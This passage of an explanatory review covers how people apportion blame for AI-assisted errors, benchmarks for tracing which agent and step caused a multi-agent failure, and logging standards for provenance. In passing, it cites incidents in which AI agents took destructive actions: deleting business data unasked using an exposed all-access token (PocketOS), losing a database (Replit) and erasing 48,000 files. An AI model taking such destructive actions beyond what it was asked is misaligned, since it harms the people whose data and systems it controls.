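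These findings suggest that readers of the PocketOS story would mostly blame the agent, because nobody had asked it to delete anything. But the user in Carro and Lagnado's second version only makes an innocent request, with no mistake comparable to PocketOS's exposed token. When the AI's developer was added to the experiment's story, participants rated the user as less of a cause but did not rate the AI any lower. A news report that leaves out the developer could therefore make the user seem more at fault.

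In *The Bot Made Me Do It*, Magni and Tang (2026) gave 341 business students in Singapore a spreadsheet from an imaginary colleague, Alex. Some spreadsheets were correct, and others had misspelled months and faulty calculations. Students held Alex slightly more responsible if ChatGPT had helped with the formulas than if a friend had (5.20 against 4.87, about 0.3 standard deviations). Magni and Tang think this is because people expect AI users to check the output, but they did not vary whether Alex had checked it. On average, students gave Alex similar performance ratings whether or not he had used AI, so the penalty for using it is less clear than the title suggests.

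### Where the blame goes when an AI can't bear it

American courts can't assign fault to an AI system, because it is not a legal person. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, tested how people reassign the blame they would otherwise give it. They recruited 199 mock jurors, taught them some basic tests of legal fault, and had each judge two of four cases. One of the four involved an AI agent that deleted business data. The jurors divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI, and the AI itself. They then learned that the AI could not bear fault, and divided the fault again.

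About 36% of the jurors blamed the AI in at least one case. One gave it 65% of the fault for the lost data because it had deleted the files without checking with anyone. Three others, judging a leaked manuscript, started with the same division: 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. They then reassigned the AI's share differently:

- One gave all 15 points to the deployer.
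- Another increased everyone's share in proportion, to 12%, 47% and 41%.
- The third raised the victim to 25% and the user to 45%, and lowered the deployer to 30%.

Whether blame has shifted unfairly depends on which of the first two answers is the right comparison. Too much blame went to the victim or user in 73% of the judgements that had blamed the AI if the deployer should answer for everything its AI does, and in 27% if jurors should only scale up the remaining shares. Where a court reduces compensation by the victim's share of fault, the third juror's change would cut the award for a $100,000 loss from $90,000 to $75,000.

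Nguyen and colleagues asked the jurors which parties had a duty to prevent the harm and which were able to prevent it. When two parties had both contributed to the harm by accident, the one with more of these features received at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons. Shuffling the shares of fault at random would have given 58%. This supports treating fault as more than causal contribution, as most courts do.

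A mock verdict isn't a legal finding. Real jurors hear witnesses, see lawyers challenge the evidence and discuss the case with each other. Tacconelli and colleagues told their participants that the doctor's decision had caused the harm, which lawyers in a real trial might dispute. Vignettes also can't show who was at fault in an actual case, because the researcher decides what each party did. In the PocketOS and Kiro incidents, much of the disagreement was about what each party had done.

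### Credit, memory and disclosure

*Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) cites earlier research in which users tended to share responsibility for good outcomes with the AI but blame a single party for bad ones, sometimes themselves and sometimes the AI. *AnchoredAI* (2025) reviews research on writing in which users consistently gave an AI less credit than they would give a human collaborator. As the AI's contribution grew, writers felt less ownership of the text but still called themselves its authors.

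*The AI Memory Gap* (2025) found that users misremember what they created with AI and what they created without it. A lawyer who denies using AI for part of a brief, as in *State v. Smith*, could therefore be sincere but wrong.

Workers also have a reason not to mention AI. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants and found that people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI (University of Arizona, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*). Programmers seem to respond by crediting AI vaguely. *The AI Attribution Paradox* (2025) found that most developers in its sample of open-source projects acknowledged AI tools in some way, but very few said that a tool had written code.

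Hiding AI use can do more harm than disclosing it if people later find out. In *The disclosure dilemma* (2025), 1,500 people read public health messages. Disclosing at the start that AI had written a message made it less credible, and readers retained 17% less of the information, but they did not lose confidence in the institution. Learning afterwards that AI had written the message substantially damaged readers' trust in the source. None of these experiments tested how disclosure changes blame for an error, which a lawyer or author deciding whether to disclose would most like to know.

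### Whether a human checker can catch the errors

Someone can fairly be blamed for missing an error only if they had a realistic chance of catching it. *Automation bias*, or undue reliance on a machine's output, reduces that chance. Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 Greek teachers reviewed unfairly harsh grades. They were more likely to let a grade stand if they thought an AI, rather than another teacher, had given it.

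People may even abandon correct answers. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes simulated drone missions in which participants classified people in images as civilians or enemies. Their first answers were mostly right, but when a robot giving random feedback disagreed, they changed their answer in most cases.

The label given to an AI may also affect how managers divide blame. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy describes an experiment in which Emma Wiles and colleagues gave 1,261 managers documents containing errors and said that an AI tool, an "AI employee" or a human had produced them. BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports that the "employee" label led managers to find 18% fewer errors, and to assign 9 percentage points less accountability to themselves and 8 points more to the AI. Rogelberg (2026),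 in *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, adds that managers who saw this label more often asked a colleague to review the work. More than 20% of the managers worked at firms that already list AI agents on their organisation charts, and the effect may be limited to such firms.

The obvious ways for firms to make checkers more careful have mixed results. Researchers at Boston University warned students that ChatGPT often summarises academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex maths. According to Scientific American, the warning made students check the summaries more often but had no significant effect on how often they checked the maths. Some students said they had run out of time. In another experiment, cash rewards and immediate feedback reduced but did not eliminate people's reliance on faulty answers. These results cast doubt on whether a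 notice telling lawyers to verify everything, like the one the firm in *Wadsworth* added, will do much when a deadline is close.

Extra work can also discourage checkers from reporting errors. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) tested 2,784 people who reviewed an AI's suggestions. Those who had to correct any error they flagged accepted more wrong suggestions than those who didn't. The same might happen at a law firm that makes associates replace every false citation they report. The firm could avoid this by having someone else find the replacements.

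However, relying on an AI is often sensible. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered quiz questions with help from AI models and rejected both of the answers offered only 7.7% of the time. The teams got 81.7% of the questions right, while people alone got slightly more than a third. Someone who overruled the models more often might have made more mistakes. Automation bias is hard to avoid because a checker who has seen many correct answers has less reason to examine the next one.

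How far automation bias excuses a missed check depends on what the check involves. A radiologist judging an ambiguous image can look carefully and still be wrong. An associate who searches for an invented court decision will usually find that it doesn't exist, so automation bias may explain a failure to search but is a weak excuse for it. Checking whether a real case supports a claim takes longer and requires judgement. Liu and colleagues found that newer models cite more cases per document than older ones, and that these cases are less familiar and each harder to verify. A firm that adopts a newer model without giving its associates more time makes them less likely to complete their checks.

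## Benchmarks: finding the step and component that caused a failure

The researchers told participants in those experiments what each party had done. After a real failure, someone has to work that out from the records. Benchmarks for failure attribution test how well people and AI models can do this. Each test item is the execution trace of an AI system that failed at a task. The test-taker must name the component responsible and the *decisive step*, the one that human annotators labelled as the cause of the failure.

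Most of the traces come from *multi-agent systems*, in which several AI agents with different jobs share a task. One might plan the work, another search the web and a third check the result.

### Who&When and the decisive error

Most later work builds on Who&When, a benchmark that Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems. In 126 of the runs, a program assembled a team of agents for the task, and these runs have at most 10 steps. The other 58 runs come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system, and the longest has 130 steps. The tasks are practical questions that often require browsing the web.

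Under the benchmark's definition, a mistake is decisive if replacing it with a correct action would have turned the failure into a success. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest is the answer. This is the but-for test applied to steps. The annotators did not rerun anything, so they had to imagine the corrected run.

The labelling was slow and took three experts 84 hours in total. If an agent had searched the web and found nothing, for example, an expert had to visit the same pages to see whether the information was there. The experts marked between 15% and 30% of their own labels as uncertain, then settled those cases by discussion.

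### Ways to search a log

The simplest method is to give a language model the whole log and ask which component and step caused the failure. Another is to show it one step at a time and stop at the first step it labels a mistake. A third is binary search, in which the model picks the half of the log that contains the mistake, then repeats the choice within that half. A log of 128 steps takes only seven choices, but one wrong choice permanently excludes the mistake from the search. If the model chose the correct half 80% of the time, it would get all seven right only 21% of the time.

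Zhang and colleagues tried these three methods on Who&When with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Reading the whole log identified the component most accurately, at 53.5% on average. Going step by step identified the step most accurately, at 14.2%, but used about five times as much text. On the short runs, reading the whole log found the decisive step less often than random guessing would have. On the longest runs, all three methods almost never found it.

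Although their accuracy on individual runs was poor, all three methods correctly identified the Magentic-One agent that most often made the decisive error. A developer could use that result to decide which agent to improve first, but not to decide who was at fault for a particular failure.

Later researchers added two approaches, both more elaborate. One gives a model tools for opening individual steps of the log, so it can move between an overview and the details. The other replays the run with a suspected mistake corrected. Chen and colleagues tested both on TraceElephant, their benchmark of 220 failed runs from three systems.

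They also found that reading the whole log worked better than going step by step for finding both the component and the step at fault, unlike in the Who&When results. They suggest that their longer traces overloaded the step-by-step method. That method may also do worse on long runs because it stops at the first apparent mistake, and long runs have more early mistakes that the system later repairs.

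### One log, two possible culprits

A benchmark needs a rule for deciding which component to blame when one makes an error and another fails to catch it. A travel-planning run in *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the verdict depends on that rule.

The user wanted a three-day trip from Plattsburgh to Fort Lauderdale for $1,200. An accommodation agent found a room listed at $317 and recorded this one-night price as the price for two nights. A verifier approved the budget and later rechecked the accommodation without catching the error. A manager agent then corrected an unrelated $100 error in the food and activities budget but did not correct the room price. The flights cost $596 and two nights in the room cost $634, which put the trip $30 over budget before food and activities.

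In LongRCA Bench, the failure is attributed to the accommodation agent. The benchmark labels the earliest step that introduced a decisive error relevant to the failure and still unrepaired at the end. An annotator can mention a verifier's missed check in the explanation, but the label stays on the origin step.

The culprit could be different under TraceElephant's rule, because Chen and colleagues count a run as recoverable as long as a later component is still responsible for catching the error. If the verifier was supposed to check prices, the decisive step was its approval. If the manager was also supposed to check the final budget, the run was recoverable until the manager let the price through, so the manager is the culprit.

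The log is identical in all these cases, but the component that had a duty to check differs, so the correct label depends on a decision about duty. Under LongRCA Bench's rule, if an agent faithfully carries out an instruction that contains an error, the fault lies with the instruction. This also assumes something about duty, namely that the agent didn't have to question the instruction. By contrast, Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility doesn't require choosing a single culprit, since several components can each have degree 1.

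The better rule depends on the purpose. LongRCA Bench's rule suits a developer who wants fewer pricing errors, because it identifies where they start. TraceElephant's rule is closer to how a court treats a lawyer who signs a brief without checking it. But it would be unfair to blame the verifier in the travel case without considering what information it could get. The search results did not show whether $317 was for one night or two, so the verifier could have caught the error only if it had another way to find the pricing rule.

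The case also shows how strict the scoring is. The accommodation agent made the same mistake about five rooms in a single output, which the log records as steps 73 to 77. The correct answer is step 73, the first of the five. A model that answered step 74, where the room in the final itinerary appears, would get no credit for an exact match.

The travel benchmark's own checker had failed the itinerary for other reasons and never tested the budget, so correcting the room price might not have made the run succeed. In that case, the pricing error would not be decisive under Who&When's definition.

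That definition also has the but-for test's usual trouble with two errors that are each enough to cause the failure. The run still fails if only one is corrected, so neither counts as decisive unless correcting one also repairs the other. When errors jointly contribute to a failure, *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) selects the one whose correction would reduce the failure most. It estimates this by having a model simulate the outcome after each correction and comparing the result with the right answer. This rule still leaves a tie if a brief contains two fabricated passages and the judge would impose the same sanction for either.

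### How often people agree

For LongRCA Bench, 22 graduate students in computer science labelled the runs, typically spending 30 to 40 minutes on each. They had written rules to follow and had practised on 100 other runs. Zhang and colleagues compared 310 pairs of labels in which two students had independently judged the same run. The students named the same component in 66.1% of pairs and exactly the same step in 40.3%.

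In these disagreements, the two students rarely chose steps close together. Their choices were more than 20 steps apart in 38.1% of all pairs. They chose the same step only 59% of the time when they blamed the same component, and almost never when they blamed different ones. The two students in many pairs seem to have had different explanations of the failure. Two experts settled the disputed cases, and the researchers dropped 60 of the 1,200 runs because their labels were invalid, ambiguous or poorly supported. The remaining runs may therefore be somewhat easier to attribute than failures in general.

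TraceElephant's agreement figures, 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step, are values of Krippendorff's alpha, which allows for the fact that people sometimes agree by luck. Its formula is

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance).

An alpha of 0.72 means that the three experts disagreed about the component 28% as much as they would have by chance. If there were four components, each equally likely to be blamed, two people choosing at random would disagree 75% of the time, and the experts would have disagreed 21% of the time. Two random choices of step from a long log would rarely match, so an alpha of 0.64 would mean slightly more than 64% exact agreement if near misses earned no credit. Chen and colleagues don't say whether near misses earned credit, or how many runs more than one expert labelled.

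*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Tanjim and colleagues, 2026) describes a third benchmark, MP-Bench, which has 289 runs. Three hired experts, each with at least five years' experience in AI, judged every step of every run. They could flag as many steps as they liked, and explained each choice. Pairs of experts differed in up to about 60% of cases. Of the steps that at least one expert flagged, all three flagged 16.2%, two flagged 27.8%, and only one flagged 56.1%.

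| Benchmark | Agreement on component | Agreement on step |
|---|---|---|
| LongRCA Bench | 66.1% of pairs | 40.3% of pairs |
| TraceElephant, first round | Alpha 0.72 | Alpha 0.64 |
| MP-Bench | Not reported | Experts differed in up to about 60% of cases |

These figures are not directly comparable because the measures, instructions and lengths of the runs all differ. MP-Bench deliberately gave its experts no guidance about which point of view to take, which makes disagreement more likely. One expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another might think it reasonable to start by writing code. But LongRCA Bench's annotators had a detailed rule and still disagreed on the exact step in more than half of cases, so better instructions alone probably won't eliminate disagreement.

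### How well models trace errors in long runs

LongRCA Bench contains 1,140 failed runs, which average 156 steps. In half of them, at least 48 steps follow the one that introduced the error. Travel planning accounts for 60% of the runs, and the rest include repairing software, using a website and working in a computer terminal.

Zhang and colleagues also propose a method, RCTA. It has a model summarise the log in sections, uses the summaries to pick suspicious steps, and retrieves the original text of those steps. It then looks up any instructions the agents involved received, and prompts the model to determine whether the error was already in an instruction or first appeared when an agent carried it out.

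The table gives results for all 1,140 runs with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. ECHO combines several analyses of the same log by voting. The last row is a crude baseline that always names the component most often responsible in runs from the same source.

| Method | Correct component | Exact step |
|---|---|---|
| RCTA | 51.1% | 24.1% |
| ECHO | 27.5% | 13.2% |
| Reading the whole log | 26.2% | 7.6% |
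| Step by step | 22.2% | 5.3% |
| Binary search | 23.0% | 3.4% |
| FALAT | 19.0% | 2.8% |
| Always naming the commonest component | 40.3% | Not applicable |

The baseline's 40.3% matches the annotators' agreement on the exact step only by coincidence. The baseline is hard to beat because it uses the correct labels to find which component is most often at fault, and an investigator wouldn't normally have those labels. Even so, five of the six methods scored lower, so their component scores are weak evidence that they can diagnose failures. RCTA beat the baseline by about 11 points overall, but did no better than the baseline on one of the five sources.

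RCTA's answers also vary from one attempt to the next. Zhang and colleagues applied the method three times to the same sample of 30 runs, and it identified the correct step in 26.7%, 30% and 43.3% of them. Any two attempts named the same step in only 50% to 57% of the runs. A firm that used such a tool to investigate an employee's mistake could reach a different conclusion about who was at fault by using it again.

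RCTA's advantage seems to come partly from the instructions it looks up. In 41 runs where the decisive error was in an instruction from one agent to another, the method found the step 51.2% of the time, but only 24.4% without those instructions. In 39 comparable runs where the error lay elsewhere, removing the instructions made no difference. The groups are small and the check was exploratory, but the result is consistent with the instructions helping to separate an agent's own errors from those it inherited.

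### Whether one right answer is too strict

In and colleagues, who developed MP-Bench, think that earlier benchmarks make models look worse than they are. If experts can reasonably blame different steps, a model gets no credit for naming one expert's choice when the official label is another's. They therefore rank the steps in each run by how many experts flagged them. They then ask a model for its answer three times, rank the steps by how many of its answers name them, and compare the two rankings. A model scores 1 if its ranking matches the experts', and steps that more experts flagged count for more.

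By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 on short runs and 0.44 on long ones, compared with 0.31 and 0.13 for random rankings. In and colleagues conclude that models did poorly on earlier benchmarks because those benchmarks assumed a single right answer, not because the models lacked ability.

They are probably right that a single answer is too strict, but their experiment doesn't show how much this matters. Most of their models are newer than the GPT-4o used for Who&When's main results. They also use a different kind of score, on which a model can do fairly well without putting the most important step first. To isolate the effect of allowing several answers, they would have to score the same models on the same runs both ways.

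LongRCA Bench gives a rough upper limit on the effect. On the 294 runs with more than one independent label, RCTA matched the final label 21.8% of the time. When Zhang and colleagues scored it against one student's original label, picked at random for each run, it matched 23.5% of the time on average. Nearly all these runs had two labels, so accepting either one could raise the match rate to about 47% at most, and RCTA would still have missed every student's label in more than half of the runs.

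### Scores for newer models

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* gives Who&When scores for two OpenAI models and three of Anthropic's Claude models. All five answered from the log without any special method. The table also includes GPT-4o with EMFA, a more elaborate method that Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) present in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*.

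| Model | Component, short runs | Component, long runs | Step, short runs | Step, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 57.1% | 50.8% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 67.9% | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1% | 67.9% | 42.9% | 28.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 78.6% | 46.0% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 82.1% | 50.8% | 35.7% |
| GPT-4o with EMFA | 66.7% | 74.1% | 50.0% | 32.8% |

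This is a large improvement over the original Who&When tests, where GPT-4o's best scores for finding the exact step were about 26% on short runs and 12% on long ones. The 12% score came from combining two methods. Differences between the newer models mean much less, because the percentages are consistent with a test on only 63 short runs and 28 long ones. If so, Claude Opus 4.8 beat Opus 5 by a single run on the long ones.

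EMFA starts from the step where the failure became visible and works backwards through the information that led to it. It also looks for loops in which agents keep trying the same thing without progress. This produces a shortlist of up to four steps, and the model predicts whether correcting each one would have prevented the failure. Liao and colleagues don't rerun anything to test these predictions. The method also includes rules for recurring disputes, such as whether to blame the agent that wrote a faulty plan or the one that carried it out. Part of its accuracy may therefore come from assigning responsibility in the same way as the people who labelled the runs.

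EMFA found the exact step more often than the ten other methods Liao and colleagues compared it with, but newer models do about as well just by reading the log. EMFA was also less accurate with three newer open-weight models than with GPT-4o, so it may suit GPT-4o particularly well.

Methods still have much room to improve on harder tests. On a fixed sample of 200 runs from LongRCA Bench, with equal numbers from each source, RCTA found the exact step that caused the failure in 30.0% of runs with GPT-5.6 Sol and 31.5% with Kimi K3. GPT-5.6 Sol found the step in 17.0% of runs when it read the whole log instead. Zhang and colleagues tried all six methods with each of four models, and none of the 24 combinations found the step in 56 of the 200 runs.

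Small models may contain more information about the decisive step than their answers show. *A Mechanistic Study* trained a simple classifier on the numbers that models compute internally while reading a log. For the model Qwen 7B, this classifier found the step in 47.6% of short runs, while the model's own answers were correct in at most 14.3%. The study calls this a "knows-but-won't-say" gap. But the classifier, unlike the model, was trained on Who&When's labels, so some of its advantage could come from learning what kinds of steps the annotators tended to choose.

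### What missing records cost

Who&When's logs mostly show what each agent produced, but not what it received. If a writing agent states a false figure, the log may not show whether the agent invented the figure or copied it from a message. Chen and colleagues estimate that developers could not reliably assign fault from these logs for at least 21% of Who&When's failures.

The traces in TraceElephant come from a program placed between each system and its language model, which recorded every request and response, along with any visible use of tools. The traces therefore include each component's inputs and outputs. They also include metadata about the system, such as the task, each agent's instructions and tools, and a description of how the agents fit together.

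Chen and colleagues then removed some of these records to see how much accuracy would fall. The table shows the results for GPT-4o, which also had the right answer to each task or, for software tasks, the test results.

| Records available | Component, investigating agent | Step, investigating agent | Component, whole log | Step, whole log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.16 |
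| Outputs and metadata | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| Outputs and inputs | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| Outputs, inputs and metadata | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.28 |

The full records raised the investigating agent's accuracy from 0.17 to 0.30 for the step and from 0.54 to 0.66 for the component. Chen and colleagues describe these as improvements of 76% and 22%, and conclude that finding the step depends more on complete records. That is true in relative terms because accuracy for the step started so low, but the absolute gains are nearly equal, at 13 and 12 percentage points.

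Inputs and metadata helped much more together than separately. Adding only metadata raised the investigating agent's accuracy at identifying the component by 2 points and adding only inputs raised it by 3, but adding both raised it by 12. This is probably because the metadata describes what a component was supposed to do, while the inputs show what it had to work with. An investigator needs both to judge whether the component failed. This is especially true under TraceElephant's rule, since an investigator can't blame a verifier for missing an error without knowing what it was supposed to verify.

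The result supports keeping both kinds of record, although the test used one older model and three systems. A newer model might guess more of the missing context, but it could not recover a fact that appeared only in an unsaved message.

Early errors are hard to find even with complete records. In TraceElephant's Magentic-One runs, accuracy in identifying the step was 52% when the decisive error came in the last third of the run and 8% when it came in the first third. Chen and colleagues suggest that late errors tend to produce visible contradictions or crashes soon after, while the effects of a bad plan may not show until much later.

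### How much replay adds

Pakhomov and Nijkamp's objection to labels based only on reading applies to all four benchmarks, whose annotators judged finished logs. However, Chen and colleagues did use replay to test a model's diagnoses. Their investigating agent proposes up to three steps that may have been decisive, along with what should have happened at each. The researchers then rerun the system up to a proposed step and change the request there to steer the component away from the mistake. If the next three steps go as predicted, the diagnosis gains support.

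Replay raised accuracy in finding the step from 30.3% to 33.3%, which is about six more runs out of 220. Accuracy in finding the component barely changed, from 65.9% to 66.7%. When the model did not have the right answer to the task, replay raised its accuracy in finding the step from 26.1% to 27.6%.

The small gain may reflect the limits of this kind of replay. It stops after three steps, so it can show that a correction improved what happened next, but not that the whole task would have succeeded. Chen and colleagues chose a short window because longer runs accumulate random variation, and because many systems had design problems that would have made them fail anyway. Replay also can't help if the decisive step isn't among those the investigating agent suspects.

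### From agents' logs to work shared with people

All these benchmarks use runs of AI agents on set tasks, with no human co-workers in the log. LongRCA Bench attributes four failures to a role called "human" but doesn't explain the role, which may just be the message that set the task. None of the benchmarks tests whether anyone can trace an error through a document that an associate edits and a partner signs. Such a test would need provenance records as well as the AI system's log.

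In one respect, though, a false citation is easier to trace than most of these failures. Someone investigating the brief knows the exact name of the invented decision and can search the log for its first appearance, whereas someone analysing a failed travel plan may know only that the plan was wrong. If the name is in the model's output but in nothing the model received, it entered at the drafting step, and no expert judgement is needed to establish this.

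That shortcut works only for errors with distinctive wording. If the brief attributes to a real decision something that isn't in it, the decision's name will appear in both correct and incorrect passages. The investigator then has to read each version to find where the meaning changed, and two careful readers may disagree about which edit changed it.

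## What to record so that an error can be traced

An investigator can find where an invented decision first appeared only if somebody kept a log. A firm has to choose what to record before it knows which error it will need to trace, so it should start from the questions investigators usually ask.

### Six questions and the fields that answer them

| Question | What to keep | A case that turned on it |
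|---|---|---|
| What did each step receive and produce? | Full inputs and outputs, including instructions | Replit, where nobody showed whether the agent had the page on restoring databases |
| Who or what acted? | Person or account, model version, settings | The New York lawyer who couldn't recall which AI tool he had used |
| What could it do? | Permissions at that moment | PocketOS, where the agent found a token with access to the whole account |
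| What did its tools return? | Each result, exactly as received | The travel plan, where a listing gave $317 without saying for how many nights |
| Who approved what? | Name, time and exact version | Amazon's Kiro outage, where a second approval was missing |
| What did the approver see? | The file, summary or screen shown | *Wadsworth*, where two of the three signers apparently never received the draft |

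On the benchmark, Chen and colleagues' investigating agent found the decisive step much more often with full records, which supports keeping inputs as well as outputs.

It matters which exact version of a document each person checked, because a check covers only what the checker saw. If an associate looks up every citation on Monday and a formatting tool rewrites one on Tuesday, the firm files a brief with a citation that nobody has checked. A log can identify each version by its *hash*, a short string that a computer calculates from the file's contents. Changing even one comma gives a different hash.

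All six questions are about events, but fault for a missed check also depends on who was supposed to do it. So the record should include the rule in force at the time for who checks what, and the firm should write that rule down before the work starts. Otherwise people will argue about who was responsible for the check when they already know who would be blamed.

### A record for the brief

Call the invented decision *Orrin v. Tasker*. A compact record of the firm's five steps could look like this.

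| Step | Who or what acted | Received | Produced | Citation check required? | Check on record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Draft | Language model, with version and settings | The associate's request for a paragraph on late delivery; no search results | Paragraph citing *Orrin v. Tasker* | No | No |
| 2. Format | Citation tool, with version | Paragraph from step 1 | Same citation in the court's style | No | No |
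| 3. Edit | Associate | Paragraph from step 2 | Shorter paragraph, same citation | Yes, firm procedure | No |
| 4. Sign | Partner | Whole brief, with no list of checked citations | Signature on that version | Yes, court rule | No |
| 5. File | Clerk | Signed brief | Court's receipt | No | No |

The investigator finds the origin step by comparing what each step received with what it produced. The name *Orrin v. Tasker* is in the model's output but in nothing the model received, so the error entered at step 1. The investigator finds the missed checks by looking for rows with "yes" in the fifth column and "no" in the sixth, which are steps 3 and 4.

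The two searches use different columns. In the variant where the formatting tool replaced a real decision, the name would first appear in the output of step 2, and the last two columns would stay the same.

The last column is the least reliable. "No" means only that the record contains no search. The associate may have looked the case up on a computer that the firm doesn't log. For a "yes", a saved page of database results is better evidence than a ticked box, because the associate could tick the box without searching. The table leaves out permissions. They matter little when every step only edits text, but a coding agent's record would need them.

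### Entities, activities and agents in PROV

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, published a general vocabulary for such records in 2013. W3C's *PROV-DM* describes provenance as information about the entities, activities and people involved in producing something. The documentation of prov, a software library for writing these records, gives the definitions:

- An *entity* is a thing "with some fixed aspects", such as one version of the paragraph.
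- An *activity* happens over a period of time and acts on or with entities, as drafting and editing do.
- An *agent* "bears some form of responsibility" for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity. It can be a person, an organisation or a piece of software.

Standard relations connect them. The first paragraph "was generated by" the drafting, and the associate's paragraph "was derived from" the formatted one. Dublin Core, which maintains vocabularies for describing documents and data, also lists delegation as a relation, so the record can show that the model acted on the associate's behalf.

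PROV is good at showing which version came from which, and who or what took part. A record can also link an agent's part in an activity to a *plan*, so the firm could attach its citation procedure to the associate's edit. But PROV has no ready-made fields for a model's settings, permissions or what an approver saw, so users have to add their own.

"Responsibility" also has a much looser meaning in PROV than in court. A model that drafts a paragraph and a clerk who files it are both agents, whether or not either had a duty to check anything. If the record contains no checking activity, it may mean that nobody checked or that the check wasn't recorded.

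### Model calls in OpenTelemetry

PROV can describe almost any process, but somebody has to collect the facts. Many developers do this with OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that provides tools and shared names for recording what software does. Its basic unit is the *span*, which records the start, end and attributes of one operation. Spans can be nested, so the span for an agent's task can contain one for each model call and each tool call.

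OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers calls in which a model generates a response or requests a tool. The span's name should combine the operation and the model. Its attributes include settings such as temperature, with separate attributes for the model the program requested and the model that answered. The distinction matters when a customer requests a model by a general name and the provider chooses the version.

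The invented decision might still be missing from the trace. Developers have to turn on the recording of prompts and responses, according to Greptime (2026), a company that makes a database for monitoring data. If the firm had left this off, the trace would show which model its software called, when, and how much text came back, but not the text itself. An investigator would know that the model was used but not whether it wrote *Orrin v. Tasker*.

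OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* is also unfinished, with the status "Development". It says that existing recording tools should keep their current default version of the conventions and let users opt in to the latest one. This avoids breaking older systems, but two programs in one pipeline may record the same fact under different names.

With content capture on, OpenTelemetry records enough to answer most questions about models and their tools. It can't record the associate's edits in an ordinary word processor, or the partner reading a printout. It can record that a person clicked "approve" if a developer adds a span for that, but the developer must also save what was on the screen. In the case of the 48,000 lost files, for instance, an approval prompt might have displayed only a command to empty a test folder. A user who approved it would have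 had no warning about the junctions.

### Which lines an agent wrote

Programmers already keep a history of edits in Git, which saves each set of changes as a *commit*. The command *git blame* shows which commit last changed each line. Two newer designs also record whether a person or an AI wrote each line.

Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) is a draft format in which each record lists files, the AI conversations that contributed to each file, and which range of lines came from each conversation. It classifies the contributor as human, AI, mixed or unknown. To trace a line, a developer runs git blame to find the commit, opens the record for that commit, and finds the range that contained the line in that commit.

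Most of the useful fields are optional. The format's minimal example records that an AI wrote lines 1 to 50 of one file, but doesn't identify the model or the conversation. The contributor field can hold a model's name but not a person's, so an investigator has to get the person's name from Git. No standard field records approval. The linked conversation could show what the model received, but only for as long as its host keeps it.

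Git AI, an open-source extension to Git that is now part of OpenAI, collects similar information automatically. Each time a supported agent edits a file or runs a command, the extension compares the files with their previous state and marks the new lines as the agent's. It marks lines as human if a person changes them between agent runs. When the developer commits, Git AI stores these marks in a *git note*, which is attached to the commit but separate from it. The note lists the agent, the model and the human author, and links to the session.

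Ordinary notes are easy to lose. When developers *rebase*, moving their changes onto a newer version of the project, Git creates new commits with new identifying hashes, and the notes stay attached to the old commits. Git AI detects rebases and similar operations and rewrites the notes to match, usually within 5 to 100 milliseconds. Its known gaps include files renamed with Git's move command. Agent Trace leaves implementers to decide how to handle rebases.

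A wrong authorship label is worse than a lost one because it can mislead an investigator. Git AI relies on agents to report their own edits, so if a developer pastes in code from a chatbot in a web browser, Git AI would presumably label it as human-written. An investigator might then blame the developer for inventing something they had only copied.

Correct line labels can mislead too. Suppose the firm kept its brief in Git, with each paragraph on one line. After the associate tightened the prose, git blame would attribute the whole line to the associate, including the citation that the model had invented. The model's version would still be in the history, but the investigator would have to know that git blame shows only the latest edit to each line.

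### Linux drops its AI label

In 2026, the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, began asking contributors to add a simpler label, an "Assisted-by" line, to any commit made with an AI model's help. At first the line named the agent and the model version. In July, Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, circulated a change by another developer, Christian Brauner, that replaced both with "LLM". Brauner argued that model names advertised proprietary software and added "little or no useful information".

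What to record depends on what someone will want to find out. A reviewer reading one patch (a proposed change) may not care which model wrote it. But in an earlier debate reported by LWN, a Linux news site, a developer named Cook came to think that recording the tool would help if somebody needed to find every patch it had made. The tag "Assisted-by: LLM" doesn't name the tool, so it can't help with that search. Konstantin Ryabitsev suggested adding what the model had done, such as design, code or tests, which would at least narrow down the step where an error arose.

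Contributors often left the tag out. Kernel developer Sasha Levin counted 18,533 commits in Linux 7.3 up to its seventh release candidate, a late test version, and about 10% had the tag. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that AI use was thought to be much more common, that many contributors didn't know about the rule, and that others deliberately ignored it. Corbet mentioned at least one maintainer who removed the tags before accepting patches. Even willing contributors could be unsure when the rule applied. Boris Burkov (2026) asked in an email to the kernel list how much AI help required a tag.

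Nobody could enforce it either. In another email to the list, Stoakes (2026) quotes Vlastimil Babka's point that people can deny having used AI.

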